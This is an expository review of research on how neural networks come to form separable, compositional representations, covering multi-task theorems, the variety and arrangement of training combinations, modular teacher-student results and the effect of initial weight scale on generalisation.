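Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that under certain conditions a system must encode each factor separately. The system they consider receives a series of noisy observations of D hidden factors and must give, for each of several flat boundaries, the probability that the true values lie on the positive side. The observations may be scrambled before they reach the system, as long as the scrambling loses no information.

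The proof resembles the way a phone works out its position from its distances to several masts. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average of t observations has standard deviation σ/√t. An ideal system that starts with no expectation about the factors gives task i the probability

pᵢ = Φ(kᵢ√t/σ),

where kᵢ is the signed distance from the average observation to the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability therefore reveals the distance. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the system has made four observations, so the average has standard deviation 0.1. If the system gives an 84% probability that ripeness is above zero, its average must be one standard deviation above the boundary, at 0.1. If it gives a 2% probability that size is above zero, the average size must be about two standard deviations below, at −0.2. Together the two answers fix the estimate at (0.1, −0.2).

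For boundaries at other angles, the distances give a set of linear equations. If the rows of C are the directions perpendicular to the boundaries and **b** holds their offsets, the estimate **μ** of the factors is

**μ** = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(**k** + **b**).

A system that gives the right probabilities must therefore carry this estimate in its internal state. In a network with the usual S-shaped output function, the estimate is approximately linear in the activity of the last hidden layer, because the output function closely resembles Φ and inverting it nearly undoes Φ. One linear readout then recovers each factor across the whole space, which is much more than ordinary decodability on a small grid guarantees.

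The theorem applies to any architecture, but its conditions are strict. The system must give optimal probabilities for every task, and the task boundaries must be flat in the space of factors. There must be noise, because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and would carry no information about distance from the boundary. The system also needs at least D tasks, whose boundaries together depend on every direction in the factor space.

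That last condition depends more on which tasks the system learns than on how many. Two tasks are enough if one concerns ripeness and the other size, but a hundred tasks about ripeness alone are not. Adding tasks beyond D mainly makes the estimate more robust. Vafidis and colleagues expect its error to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, if the network is imperfect but its errors are independent and average to zero. With many random boundaries, the directions for the factors also become perpendicular. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the factor codes are present. The same layer may also contain conjunctive activity, and a readout fitted to part of the space might rely on that activity.

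Experiments suggest that trained networks mostly avoid this problem. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 64 units on two factors, then fitted a readout on three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, against 0.97 for a readout fitted on all four. With more than two factors, scores were poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and rose once the numbers matched, although the rise was gradual in recurrent networks. A small transformer with the GPT-2 design scored almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as factors. Training with more noise had a similar effect to training on more tasks, so networks trained on 3 tasks could match networks trained on 12. The codes also persisted when the two factors were strongly correlated, up to about 0.97, but broke down when the correlation was perfect.

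The result was different when the network performed one task at a time. In a further experiment, a recurrent network was cued to judge either which of two quantities was larger or whether their sum was above zero. Although the boundaries of these two tasks cover both directions in the factor space, the network solved them in separate regions of its activity space, and a readout could not recover the two quantities. The experiment used only two tasks, so many cued tasks might still produce shared codes.

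The cue is probably more important here than the timing. In one variant Johnston and Fusi tried, each training example also gave feedback on a single task, and separate codes still emerged. But those networks had no cue indicating which answer would count, so they had to compute all of them, whereas a cued network can discard information the current task does not need.

### More values, more combinations or more images

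The experiments so far used continuous factors, and their training covered the whole space of stimuli. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, leaves some combinations of features out of training. Its networks name two features of a picture, such as the colour and the digit. Each feature takes n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other feature, so a network trains on n × k of the n² combinations, a share of k/n. With ten values and k = 2, that is 20 of 100. The factors are features of the picture, and the task of naming them stays the same throughout.

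Most of the experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, trained from scratch. Uselis and colleagues deliberately favored the networks, for example by choosing the point in training with the best accuracy on the test combinations, so the scores are optimistic. Even so, with three values per feature and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100% on trained combinations and much lower on new ones. Accuracy in recognizing digits fell by around 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy held up fairly well for at least one feature, such as the orientation of abstract shapes, where it fell by only 3%.

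More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures on two datasets, and to as many as 120,000 on two others, and accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower. This test is less informative than it looks because it used k = 1, where each colour always appears with the same digit, as on the diagonal of the three-by-three grid. A network can then name the digit from the colour alone, and extra pictures of the same pairs would not reveal the mistake. More pictures also did not help in a better test, which used photographs of real objects and k = 2, where each value appears with two others.

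More variety did help, in three different ways:

- **Raising k with n fixed.** The network sees a larger share of the same grid.
- **Raising n with k = n − 1.** The network learns more values, and the share rises too, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten.
- **Raising n with k fixed.** The network learns more values, but the share falls. With k = 2 it goes from 50% with four values to 20% with ten.

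Accuracy on new combinations also improved in the last case, even though guessing becomes harder as the number of values grows. Training there was richer in one sense but poorer in the other, because the share of combinations it covered fell. A low share of trained combinations is evidently less of an obstacle when each factor has many values. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of values, because the number of distinct combinations in training also rises in all three cases, from 8 to 20 in the example with k = 2.

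Uselis and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activity while varying the share of combinations, with n at its maximum. They group the networks into three phases according to the share each was trained on. Below about 10%, a linear readout recovered the features with less than 80% accuracy, and the networks named features in new combinations no better than chance. At moderate shares, up to about 75%, the features were fully decodable and accuracy on new combinations was 60% to 80%. The codes were strongly additive only above 75%, with an R² above 0.8 and nearly perpendicular directions for the two features. In this phase, accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

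An R² of 0.8 is far above the average for random vectors on grids of this size, so the networks in the last phase had additive codes. Networks in the middle phase had easily readable codes but still made many errors, which fits the distinction between decodable and separable codes.

The thresholds are not universal, though, and even when training covers a very high share of the combinations, accuracy on new ones evidently also depends on the images and the network. On coloured digits, ResNet-50 reached 66% on new combinations after training on 40% of the combinations, and 95% after training on 80%. On abstract shapes in 14 colours, it reached only 80% after training on 13 of every 14 combinations. A vision transformer reached 66% on the same shapes, and 57% with twice as many pictures.

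*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports a similar effect of variety in more complex computer-generated scenes. Across three datasets and all the image encoders tested, training on a smaller part of the visual space raised accuracy on familiar combinations, because there were fewer to learn, but lowered accuracy on new ones. High accuracy on familiar combinations can therefore result from a lack of variety in training.

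### Why additive codes need so few examples

Uselis and colleagues prove that once the codes are additive, two combinations per value are enough to generalise to all the others. Let **u**ᵢ be the vector for value i of one feature and **v**ⱼ the vector for value j of the other. With three values and k = 2, training supplies six sums:

**u**₁ + **v**₁, **u**₁ + **v**₂, **u**₂ + **v**₂, **u**₂ + **v**₃, **u**₃ + **v**₃ and **u**₃ + **v**₁.

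The three missing sums follow by addition and subtraction. For example,

**u**₁ + **v**₃ = (**u**₁ + **v**₂) − (**u**₂ + **v**₂) + (**u**₂ + **v**₃).

The general proof solves the 2n training sums as equations in 2n unknown vectors, then constructs a classifier that isolates each feature. The second step requires the vectors to be as independent as possible, so that they span 2n − 1 dimensions.

The proof makes a small error in describing the 2n equations as independent, since only 2n − 1 of them are. Adding any vector to every **u** and subtracting it from every **v** leaves every sum unchanged. The conclusion still holds, because the equations determine every missing sum even though they do not determine the individual vectors. But this depends on which combinations the network sees. In the design of Uselis and colleagues, the training combinations form one closed chain through all the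 values. With four values per feature, training on two separate two-by-two blocks would also include every value twice, but it would not determine the sums that pair values from different blocks.

The theorem also assumes that the codes are already additive, which in the experiments happened only after training on more than 75% of combinations. It shows how little training a new readout would need in such a network, but not how to produce additive codes with little training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves the converse, that additive codes are necessary for this kind of generalisation.

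Large pretrained networks might already have acquired additive codes from their much broader training. Uselis and colleagues tested this by applying the method of the proof to several such networks, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learned from pictures without labels. They estimated a vector for each value from two combinations and used these vectors to classify new combinations. Perfectly additive codes would have given perfect accuracy. CLIP or the second version of DINO exceeded 90% on some features, including colour, digit, orientation and background, but no network did so on all of them. CLIP was best with colour, and DINO with properties such as shape and scale.

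Uselis and colleagues also trained classifiers on the frozen activity of the pretrained networks, training on some combinations and testing on the rest. On the abstract shapes, a small nonlinear classifier on top of the large DINO model scored 70% after training on a quarter of the combinations and 95% after training on 93% of them. For CLIP, the scores were 64% and 84%. Both did better overall than a network trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for varied examples but did not remove it. One possible reason is that large datasets are less varied than their size suggests. Uselis and colleagues found that most possible pairs of nouns and adjectives never occurred in the captions of LAION-400M, a widely used collection of 400 million pictures.

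### Variety in an agent's experience

Hill and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the environment matters. As their agent in the simulated room practised negating more words, its accuracy on new negated instructions rose, while its accuracy on the training instructions fell from 1.00 with 6 words to 0.91 with 100. The researchers suspect that with few words the agent learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in its training set. That reading works for every trained instruction but fails on new ones. It also gets more complicated with each added object, so the result fits the ruling-out argument well.

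Another of their experiments varied what the agent saw and kept the instructions the same. The agent practised putting three objects on a bed and was then tested on seven others that it had learned only to pick up. In a flat grid world seen from above, accuracy on the test objects was 0.40. It rose to 0.60 when the view of the same grid was centred on the agent and scrolled as it moved, and it was 0.63 in a three-dimensional room. The scrolling view improved generalisation even though it made the training task harder, lowering training accuracy from 0.99 to 0.93.

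The number of objects and the share of combinations were the same in all three worlds, so neither kind of richness can explain the difference. Hill and colleagues suggest that a view centred on the agent helps because the agent always appears in the same place, which makes it easier to reuse what it has learned. They also found that movement helped. An agent that walked up to objects of a named colour and shape identified new combinations perfectly, while the same architecture trained on single still pictures reached 80% accuracy. Moving around gives the agent many views of each object, which the researchers compare to enlarging the training set artificially.

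With five agents per condition, the differences in performance on the putting task were statistically reliable, but these experiments measured only behaviour. Hill and colleagues did not examine whether the better agents had separate codes for "put" and for each object, and they say they cannot explain why the agents generalised.

### What grows along with variety

In most of these studies, variety and structure increase together. In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, each random boundary depends on nearly all the factors, so every new task overlaps with every earlier one. A network trained on nine tasks therefore gets more practice than one trained on three, and each factor also affects many more of its decisions. The random box tasks are the only case where the number of tasks grew without this overlap, and they did not produce the separate codes. The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues also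 points toward structure rather than the number of tasks, since it requires only enough tasks to cover every factor.

The image experiments are a little more informative. Every training set with k of 2 or more already links all the values in one connected chain, so the improvement from higher values of k cannot come from joining separate groups. It may still come from the denser overlap as combinations are added. Separating the effect of overlap from that of the number of tasks would require training sets with equal numbers of tasks but different patterns of overlap. Zhang and colleagues later attempted a similar comparison.

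Most of the separate codes described here are for factors of a stimulus, such as colour, size or position, rather than factors of a task. When Johnston and Fusi, and Vafidis and colleagues, added a signal that changed the task, their networks tended to develop codes specific to each context. Evidence that networks learn to separate the features of an object in a rich environment is therefore fairly weak evidence that they would also learn to separate "attend to shape" from "answer with the middle finger".

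## The view that the arrangement of the training tasks decides

On this view, a network forms reusable codes when its training tasks overlap in a way that determines what each part contributes, and the number of tasks matters much less. Two training sets with the same number of tasks can differ greatly in how much information they provide about the remaining tasks.

A small calculation shows why overlap could be so important. Suppose every task in a two-by-two grid has a single number as its value, which is the sum of a part u for the sensory cue and a part v for the motor cue. Training supplies three of the four values:

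| | Index | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| **Colour** | 3 | 5 |
| **Shape** | 4 | ? |

Switching from index to middle adds 2 in the colour row, so it must also add 2 in the shape row, which makes the missing value 6. If training supplies only the diagonal, with 3 for colour and index and 6 for shape and middle, the other two values must add up to 9, but they could be 5 and 4, or 100 and −91.

Even three cells do not determine the individual parts, since u(colour) and v(index) could be 0 and 3 or 1 and 2. As with the vectors of Uselis and colleagues, moving a constant from every v to every u leaves the sums unchanged. In a connected set of tasks, the parts can't vary in any other way. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves this for leaderboards of AI agents, where a score might be the sum of one effect for the model and another for the scaffold, the software that runs the model. If two sets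 of parts fit the same data, any change in u from one set to the other must cancel the change in v on every observed pair. Consecutive pairs in a chain share a part, so every u changes by the same constant and every v by its negative.

If the tasks fall into separate groups, each group has its own constant. If a combination takes u from group A and v from group B, its predicted value contains the term c(A) − c(B). No training task determines this term, so more practice within the groups does not help.

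The two sets of five tasks described in the introduction differ in exactly this way. The chain determines all four missing tasks, including the one farthest from the rest:

f(size, index) = f(size, ring) − f(shape, ring) + f(shape, middle) − f(colour, middle) + f(colour, index).

In the other set, four tasks form a block and the fifth stands alone. Any three tasks in the block determine the fourth, so the fourth can be used to check additivity but cannot link the block to size and ring. In general, a grid with R rows and C columns needs at least R + C − 1 training tasks, or 19 out of 100 for a ten-by-ten grid.

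With only the minimum number of connections, however, errors in the trained values can add up. If each value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the five-term prediction above has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Additional tasks create shorter or alternative routes between cues, and averaging over these routes reduces the error. Variety can therefore improve predictions even after the tasks are connected.

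The calculation also depends on additivity. If attending to shape interferes with using the middle finger, the fourth value could be anything. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a limited set of interactions. If ten attributes can each be present or absent and interact only in pairs, training on the case with no attributes, the ten single attributes and the 45 pairs is enough to determine all 1,024 combinations. But every pair that might interact has to occur in training. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in causal inference, where experiments on single actions are enough if the actions' effects are additive, but actions that interact need joint experiments.

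### Recovering the modules of a teacher

Schug and colleagues prove a comparable result for parts that combine inside a nonlinear network. Their teacher has M modules, each a full set of first-layer weights Θₘ. A task code **z** specifies how much of each module to use, and the network's output for an input **x** is

f(**x**) = **a** · ψ(W**x**), with W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M.

Here **a** holds the output weights and ψ is a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The student has the same design but has to learn its own modules, and it is never given **z**. For each task, it uses whichever code best fits the examples.

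The theorem has three main conditions. The training tasks must cover all the modules, shared modules must connect the tasks, and the student must have the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher. If such a student fits the training tasks perfectly, it can fit every combination of modules, and its modules are a linear transformation of the teacher's. Schug and colleagues also show with a counterexample for each condition that the guarantee fails without it.

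The theorem requires few training tasks, but unlimited examples of each. If a family of tasks uses the same d modules in varying amounts, d + 1 randomly drawn tasks from the family are enough. With the linking pair 3–4 included, the six-module example from the introduction has five families of two modules each, so it needs 15 tasks. A similar chain of 100 modules would need 297 tasks, although the modules can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

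The linking pair matters because a network's hidden neurons have no fixed order. Schug and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neurons and two modules that never occur together in training. In the version below, the numbers are each neuron's input from each module for one stimulus, and the output is the sum of the two neurons' activity after the ReLU.

| | Teacher's neurons | Teacher's output | Student's neurons | Student's output |
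|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 alone | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| Module 2 alone | −2 and 3 | 3 | 3 and −2 | 3 |
| Both modules | 0 and 4 | 4 | 5 and −1 | 5 |

The student has the neurons of module 2 in the opposite order. This matters only when a task adds the modules together neuron by neuron. The undetermined order of neurons corresponds to the undetermined constant in the additive grid. In the six-module example, the pair 3–4 rules out such a mismatch between the two halves of the student.

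A student that is too large can fail even when the tasks are connected. Suppose the teacher has one neuron and three modules, whose inputs to it are A, B and C, and training uses the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. A student with three neurons can compute

- ψ(A + B) + ψ(B) − ψ(B) for modules 1 and 2,
- ψ(B) + ψ(B + C) − ψ(B) for modules 2 and 3.

Both are correct because the spare terms cancel. For the new pair of modules 1 and 3, however, the student computes ψ(A) + ψ(C), whereas the teacher computes ψ(A + C). If A is 2 and C is −2, the student's answer is 2 and the teacher's is 0. The student has in effect learned a separate solution for each pair.

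In experiments, students recovered the teacher's modules well from connected tasks and noticeably less well from disconnected ones. Students slightly larger than the teacher did best, probably because some spare capacity makes training easier. But when modules were simply on or off, recovery deteriorated once the student had more than eight times as many hidden units and twice as many modules as the teacher. It did not deteriorate in larger students when the tasks used modules in continuously varying amounts.

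Another experiment comes closer to the comparison missing from the work on richness. An agent collected coloured objects in a grid world, and each task's rewards were the sum of up to three of eight hidden sets of preferences. A network predicted the value of the agent's actions. Its error on new combinations was higher when the training tasks kept the preferences in separate clusters, even though the number of training combinations was comparable. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the training tasks has its own effect, at least in a network with built-in modules.

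### What the theorem assumes

Most ordinary networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they have no built-in mechanism for adding sets of weights together and are usually much larger than their tasks require. Schug and colleagues also tested two conventional designs. One shares features across tasks but has a separate readout for each, and the other starts from the same weights for every task and then adjusts them. Both failed on new combinations of modules, even when training covered every module.

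The theorem also assumes a perfect fit and does not guarantee that gradient descent, the usual training method, will find one. In practice, the amount of data needed appeared to grow unfavourably with the number of modules.

The test is easier than the one Zhang and colleagues use, because the student sees examples of the new task and can adjust its task code to fit them, while its modules stay fixed. The students' accuracy still fell when a new task combined more modules than any training task had. This suggests that coverage and connectivity make the right solution recoverable but don't ensure that a network finds it.

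### Which combinations a network must represent

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) approach arrangement by asking when it takes less energy for each neuron to represent a single factor than for neurons to mix several. This is a stricter requirement than giving each factor a separate code, because separate codes can share neurons.

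Their basic model is a linear network that must reproduce the factor values perfectly. Its neurons cannot have negative activity, and it minimises the sum of squared activity and squared weights. If two uncorrelated factors, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 with a mean of zero, a neuron that represents only s₁ needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative activity, and so does a neuron that represents only s₂. The two baselines add 1² + 1² = 2 to the squared activity.

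A mixed neuron that represents s₁ + s₂ needs a baseline large enough to offset the lowest sum in the data, and the baseline's square is added to the activity penalty. If both factors can be −1 at once, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, which adds 4, while separate neurons need a baseline of 1 each, which adds only 2 in total. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's baseline adds only 1.44, which is less than the separate neurons' 2. The rest of the activity penalty is the same for both codes.

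For the exact condition, subtract each factor's mean and, if necessary, reverse its sign so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. Separate neurons are optimal if and only if every mixture **w** of two or more factors satisfies

(min **w** · **s**)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ(wⱼ min sⱼ)²,

where the minima are over the data and ⟨ ⟩ is an average. The extreme combinations therefore matter most, along with the correlations between factors. The condition always holds if every pair of factors occurs at all four corners: both low, both high, and each low while the other is high. The factors may still be strongly correlated.

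Dorrell and colleagues confirmed that removing a single data point at a corner could turn separate neurons into mixed ones. They then tested for the same pattern in nonlinear networks. One network received images with a single lit pixel and output which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it had within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden layer used separate neurons for each if activity was non-negative and energy was penalized, but not without those constraints.

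The researchers then made the two factors dependent in different ways. Excluding combinations at the corners led to heavy mixing, while correlations that kept the corners led to less mixing at the same level of statistical dependence. They found similar patterns in networks that reconstructed images and in recurrent networks. Any account that measures only the share of combinations in training is therefore incomplete, because the position of the missing combinations also mattered.

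The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, gave conflicting results. In one, which alternated between random and fixed reward locations, the cells kept a purely spatial code when rewards appeared. In the other, which kept the possible reward locations fixed for the day, the cells mixed location with reward. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. The codes stayed separate as the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards increased, and mixed only when every room had them. The change is this sharp partly because the networks must reconstruct their targets perfectly. A network allowed small errors can ignore very rare combinations.

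Dorrell and colleagues' condition can fail even when the tasks are connected. In the opening example, three equally common cells of a two-by-two grid determine the value of the fourth, but the inequality fails, so the most energy-efficient code contains mixed neurons. For instance, a neuron that is active only for colour with the index finger uses less energy than two neurons that represent the feature and the finger separately.

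In a linear network, this neuron's activity is still the sum of a part for the feature and a part for the finger, so the code remains additive. For the task left out of training, that sum is negative. A ReLU would replace it with zero, and the code would no longer be additive for that task. A set of tasks can therefore contain enough information to predict a new task while favouring a code that makes the prediction harder.

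### Networks that learn many cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists have also trained recurrent networks on less tidy sets of tasks, with a separate cue for each task, so the cues don't show which tasks share a part. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* describes an influential 2019 experiment in which a network learned 20 tasks that required abilities such as memory and decision-making. Clusters of units came to specialise in processes that several tasks shared, and silencing a cluster mainly affected the tasks that used its process.

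The 2019 experiment directly tested additive codes. Instead of the usual cue for "respond in the opposite direction after a delay", the researchers gave the network the cue for an opposite response, plus the cue for a delayed response, minus the cue for an ordinary response. The network performed the task well. This is the same calculation as in the two-by-two grid, but the network had already practised the fourth task with its own cue, so only the combination of cues was new. The method failed for a family of tasks that required comparing two stimuli.

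In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks to study how they reuse computations. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. In the MemoryPro task, a network receives a direction, holds it in memory and then responds in that direction. A ring of fixed points can store the direction, because the activity settles at a point on the ring and stays there. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a *dynamical motif*.

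To test whether two tasks shared a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from one task's cue to the other's and followed the fixed points. Two tasks that required remembering a direction from different input channels used the same ring. Two categorisation tasks with different response rules used the same pair of fixed points to remember a category. But between the cues for a delayed response in the opposite direction and an immediate response in the same direction, the relevant fixed point jumped, which suggests separate motifs. They caution that a different path between the two cues might have shown a smooth change.

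The strongest evidence comes from networks learning a new task, MemoryAnti, which requires remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. The researchers trained networks on other tasks, then froze their existing weights and trained only the input weights for the new cue. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one with an opposite response and one with memory, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had learned a pair of tasks without an opposite response were much slower. The number of tasks cannot explain this difference between the two pairs.

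On the grid, the successful pair is a diagonal, which covers both parts without connecting them. Additive prediction would fail here, but the networks could use feedback on the new task to find a cue that brought the two parts together. The experiment therefore supports coverage more directly than connectivity.

### Whether shared codes reflect shared computations

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, offer an explanation for shared representations that does not require networks to discover the parts their tasks have in common. They trained 30 recurrent networks on each of several pairs of simple tasks, with separate inputs and outputs for the two tasks. When only the current task's output counted in training, both tasks used the same region of activity, and in nearly all the networks a linear classifier could not tell the tasks apart from that activity. Even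 a task that required steady activity and one that required a rhythm ended up close together. When the other task's output had to stay at zero, the networks separated the two tasks.

Turner and Barak traced this to the order in which attractors form. An attractor is a pattern towards which activity moves. The first attractor to form draws in the activity from both tasks, and training adds another only if the first cannot serve both. The arrangement within a shared attractor can also be misleading. In networks that learned several mathematical functions, the steepness of two functions was a better predictor of how close their codes were than the difference between their outputs. The functions v and 1 − v have the same steepness everywhere, although one rises as the other falls.

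Networks could therefore share representations between tasks by default and separate them only when the tasks conflict. This might explain much of the pattern that Driscoll and colleagues found, because their tasks all used the same outputs, so tasks with incompatible demands could not share all their dynamics. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five decision tasks. Four tasks used largely overlapping activity, while the fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another, used nearly perpendicular directions.

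Overlapping activity is also limited evidence of a common mechanism. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) constructs two recurrent networks that have identical activity but respond differently to a small disturbance to one unit. Driscoll and colleagues' transfer results are harder to attribute to a default, because the opposite-response motif served the same function in a new task, and networks without it learned slowly.

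Driscoll and colleagues only hypothesise that the structure of the tasks produced the motifs, and they add that gradient descent may have contributed. They found evidence against the alternative that small networks reuse motifs across tasks because space is limited, since networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still reused them. The structure of the tasks seems to strongly influence which codes separate, but a shared code does not prove that a network has learned a part common to the tasks.

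### The reply from the richness side

Defenders of the richness view can accept that coverage and connectivity matter and still argue that nobody needs to design them. A sufficiently varied environment will usually supply both. The argument is easy to check for a three-by-three grid by counting the possible training sets:

| Number of tasks drawn at random | Chance that they connect all six cues |
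|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

In a ten-by-ten grid, 19 carefully chosen tasks can connect all the cues, but 19 random tasks will do so less than 1% of the time. With 50 random tasks, the chance is about 99%. Richness and careful arrangement are therefore two ways to connect the cues, and arrangement matters most when training tasks are scarce.

Johnston and Fusi's experiments give this reply some support, since their networks developed separable codes when trained on randomly drawn tasks. The researchers suggest that similar codes in the brain may result from complex behaviour.

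But real environments are not random draws from a grid. Someone who uses kitchen tools only on food and garden tools only on soil may have widely varied experience that still falls into two unconnected groups. Even a huge dataset can have large gaps, like those Uselis and colleagues found in image captions.

Choosing combinations at random is also a much less efficient way to supply the extreme ones that Dorrell and colleagues consider important. Suppose a ten-by-ten grid crosses two factors with ordered values, such as size and brightness. A random half of the combinations almost always connects the values, but it includes all four corners of the grid only about 6% of the time, and a random three quarters includes them only 31% of the time. Representing the factors in separate neurons does not strictly require all four corners, but random selection needs far more combinations to include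 them reliably than to connect the values.

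## The view that the network and its way of learning decide

In most experiments on the variety and arrangement of tasks, researchers keep the network fixed and change the tasks. They can instead keep the tasks fixed and change the initial weights, the architecture, or pressures during training such as noise and penalties on large weights. If one training set produces separate codes in some networks and conjunctive codes in others, no property of the environment guarantees compositional representations.

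### How initial weights select the kind of learning

A hidden unit with input weight w and readout weight a contributes to the output in proportion to a × w. Suppose training has to raise this product by 1. If both weights start at 10, the product must rise from 100 to 101, so each weight needs to grow by only 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, it must rise from 0.01 to 1.01, so each weight has to become about ten times as large. Across a whole layer, small relative changes like the first barely alter how the hidden units respond, which is called lazy learning. Large ones like the second reshape the units' responses to fit the task, which is called feature learning.

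*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) links the two kinds of learning to the size of the initial weights. In lazy learning, which starts from large weights, the hidden layer spreads the inputs over many random mixtures, the readout learns which mixtures to use, and the error falls exponentially. In feature learning, which starts from small weights, the error tends to stall on plateaus before it drops. Both can solve problems such as "exclusive or", where the network must give one answer if exactly one of two inputs is on and a different answer otherwise. After feature learning, the hidden units' weights point towards the four possible input patterns, whereas after lazy learning they still point in arbitrary directions.

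The kind of learning depends on more than the size of the initial weights. Scaling down a network's output also promotes feature learning, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), and Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) show in *From Lazy to Rich* that the relative size of the weights in different layers matters. The two kinds of learning lie on a continuum, and for some tasks *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the best generalisation in between.

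Flesch and colleagues review an experiment that shows how this affects task representations. People saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, and decided whether to plant each one. In one garden only leafiness determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only branchiness did. The researchers also trained networks on a simplified version. In lazy networks, the hidden activity formed a grid of the two features, like the inputs. Feature-learning networks compressed whichever feature was irrelevant in the current garden, and represented the two relevant features on planes at right angles to each other. Brain scans showed a similar arrangement in people's parietal and prefrontal cortex, and a grid in early visual areas.

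Feature learning did not make this code more compositional in the strict sense. The grid codes leafiness the same way in both gardens, whereas the networks that learned features largely removed that code in the garden where leafiness was irrelevant. Johnston and Fusi's networks developed similar context-specific codes. Feature learning fits the representation to the task, so it should produce separate codes only where the task favours them. Lazy learning keeps the arrangement of the inputs, including any separate codes they already have. However, *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism* proves that fixed representations limit the kinds of composition a network can perform.

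### The same tasks with different initial weights

In *Task Representational Dynamics For Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks*, Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito (2026) trained recurrent networks with different initial weights on a task that Ito and colleagues had given to people. The task combines a logical, a sensory and a motor rule. Accuracy on rule combinations left out of training ranged from 38% to 90%. Networks that started with small weights (a scale of 0.01) generalised to new combinations, while those that started with large weights (a scale of 3) did not develop the activity patterns associated with success.

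The researchers measured how many dimensions of the activity represented the stimulus, the rules and the response at each moment of a trial. In the networks with small initial weights, many dimensions represented the stimulus while the network was encoding it, and few represented the rules. These separate measures predicted generalisation from early in the trial, whereas the dimensionality of the activity as a whole predicted it only close to the response. A network that codes each rule separately should need few dimensions for the rules. An additive code for three rules with four options each needs at most 9 dimensions to distinguish all 64 combinations, while a fully conjunctive code can use 63. But a low count does not show that the code for each rule stays the same across combinations, so these results are weaker evidence about the representations than about generalisation.

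Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, ran a cleaner test of whether the environment is enough. They trained GPT-2 networks to apply two operations in a row to a number, chosen from adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Training included fourteen of the sixteen ordered pairs (87.5%) and left out the two that combine subtracting 2 with subtracting 8. Each operation still occurred in both positions with several partners, so the training set had coverage and was connected.

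With this environment held constant, the outcome depended on the initial weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 100 inputs, γ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025. They found three outcomes as the weights became smaller:

- With large weights, the network mostly memorised examples and did badly even on new examples of trained pairs.
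- With medium weights, it handled new examples of trained pairs but failed on the two missing pairs.
- With small weights, it succeeded on both.

Stronger weight decay, a pressure during training that shrinks the weights, pushed networks in the same direction as smaller initial weights.

The networks with medium weights had in effect learned one rule per pair, a conjunctive solution. To check this, the researchers blocked the information about the second operation in a smaller transformer and compared the outputs for inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 + 5 and 27 + 1. The outputs were similar in the network trained from small initial weights, as they should be if it computes the first step separately, but not in the network that had learned pairs.

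The same researchers removed a known failure in an image generator by making its initial weights smaller and changing nothing else. The generator had trained on four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes, and only one of the four contained a circle. Asked for a small red circle, it drew a triangle at the usual initial scale and a circle at the smaller one. If the effects of colour, shape and size are additive, the four training combinations determine the other four, so the data contained enough information for an additive solution that the generator did not find at its usual settings.

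Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found a similar effect on a task that asks whether two objects are the same. If each object is a single number, a network can solve the task with four hidden units that compute

f = |z₁ + z₂| − ρ|z₁ − z₂|,

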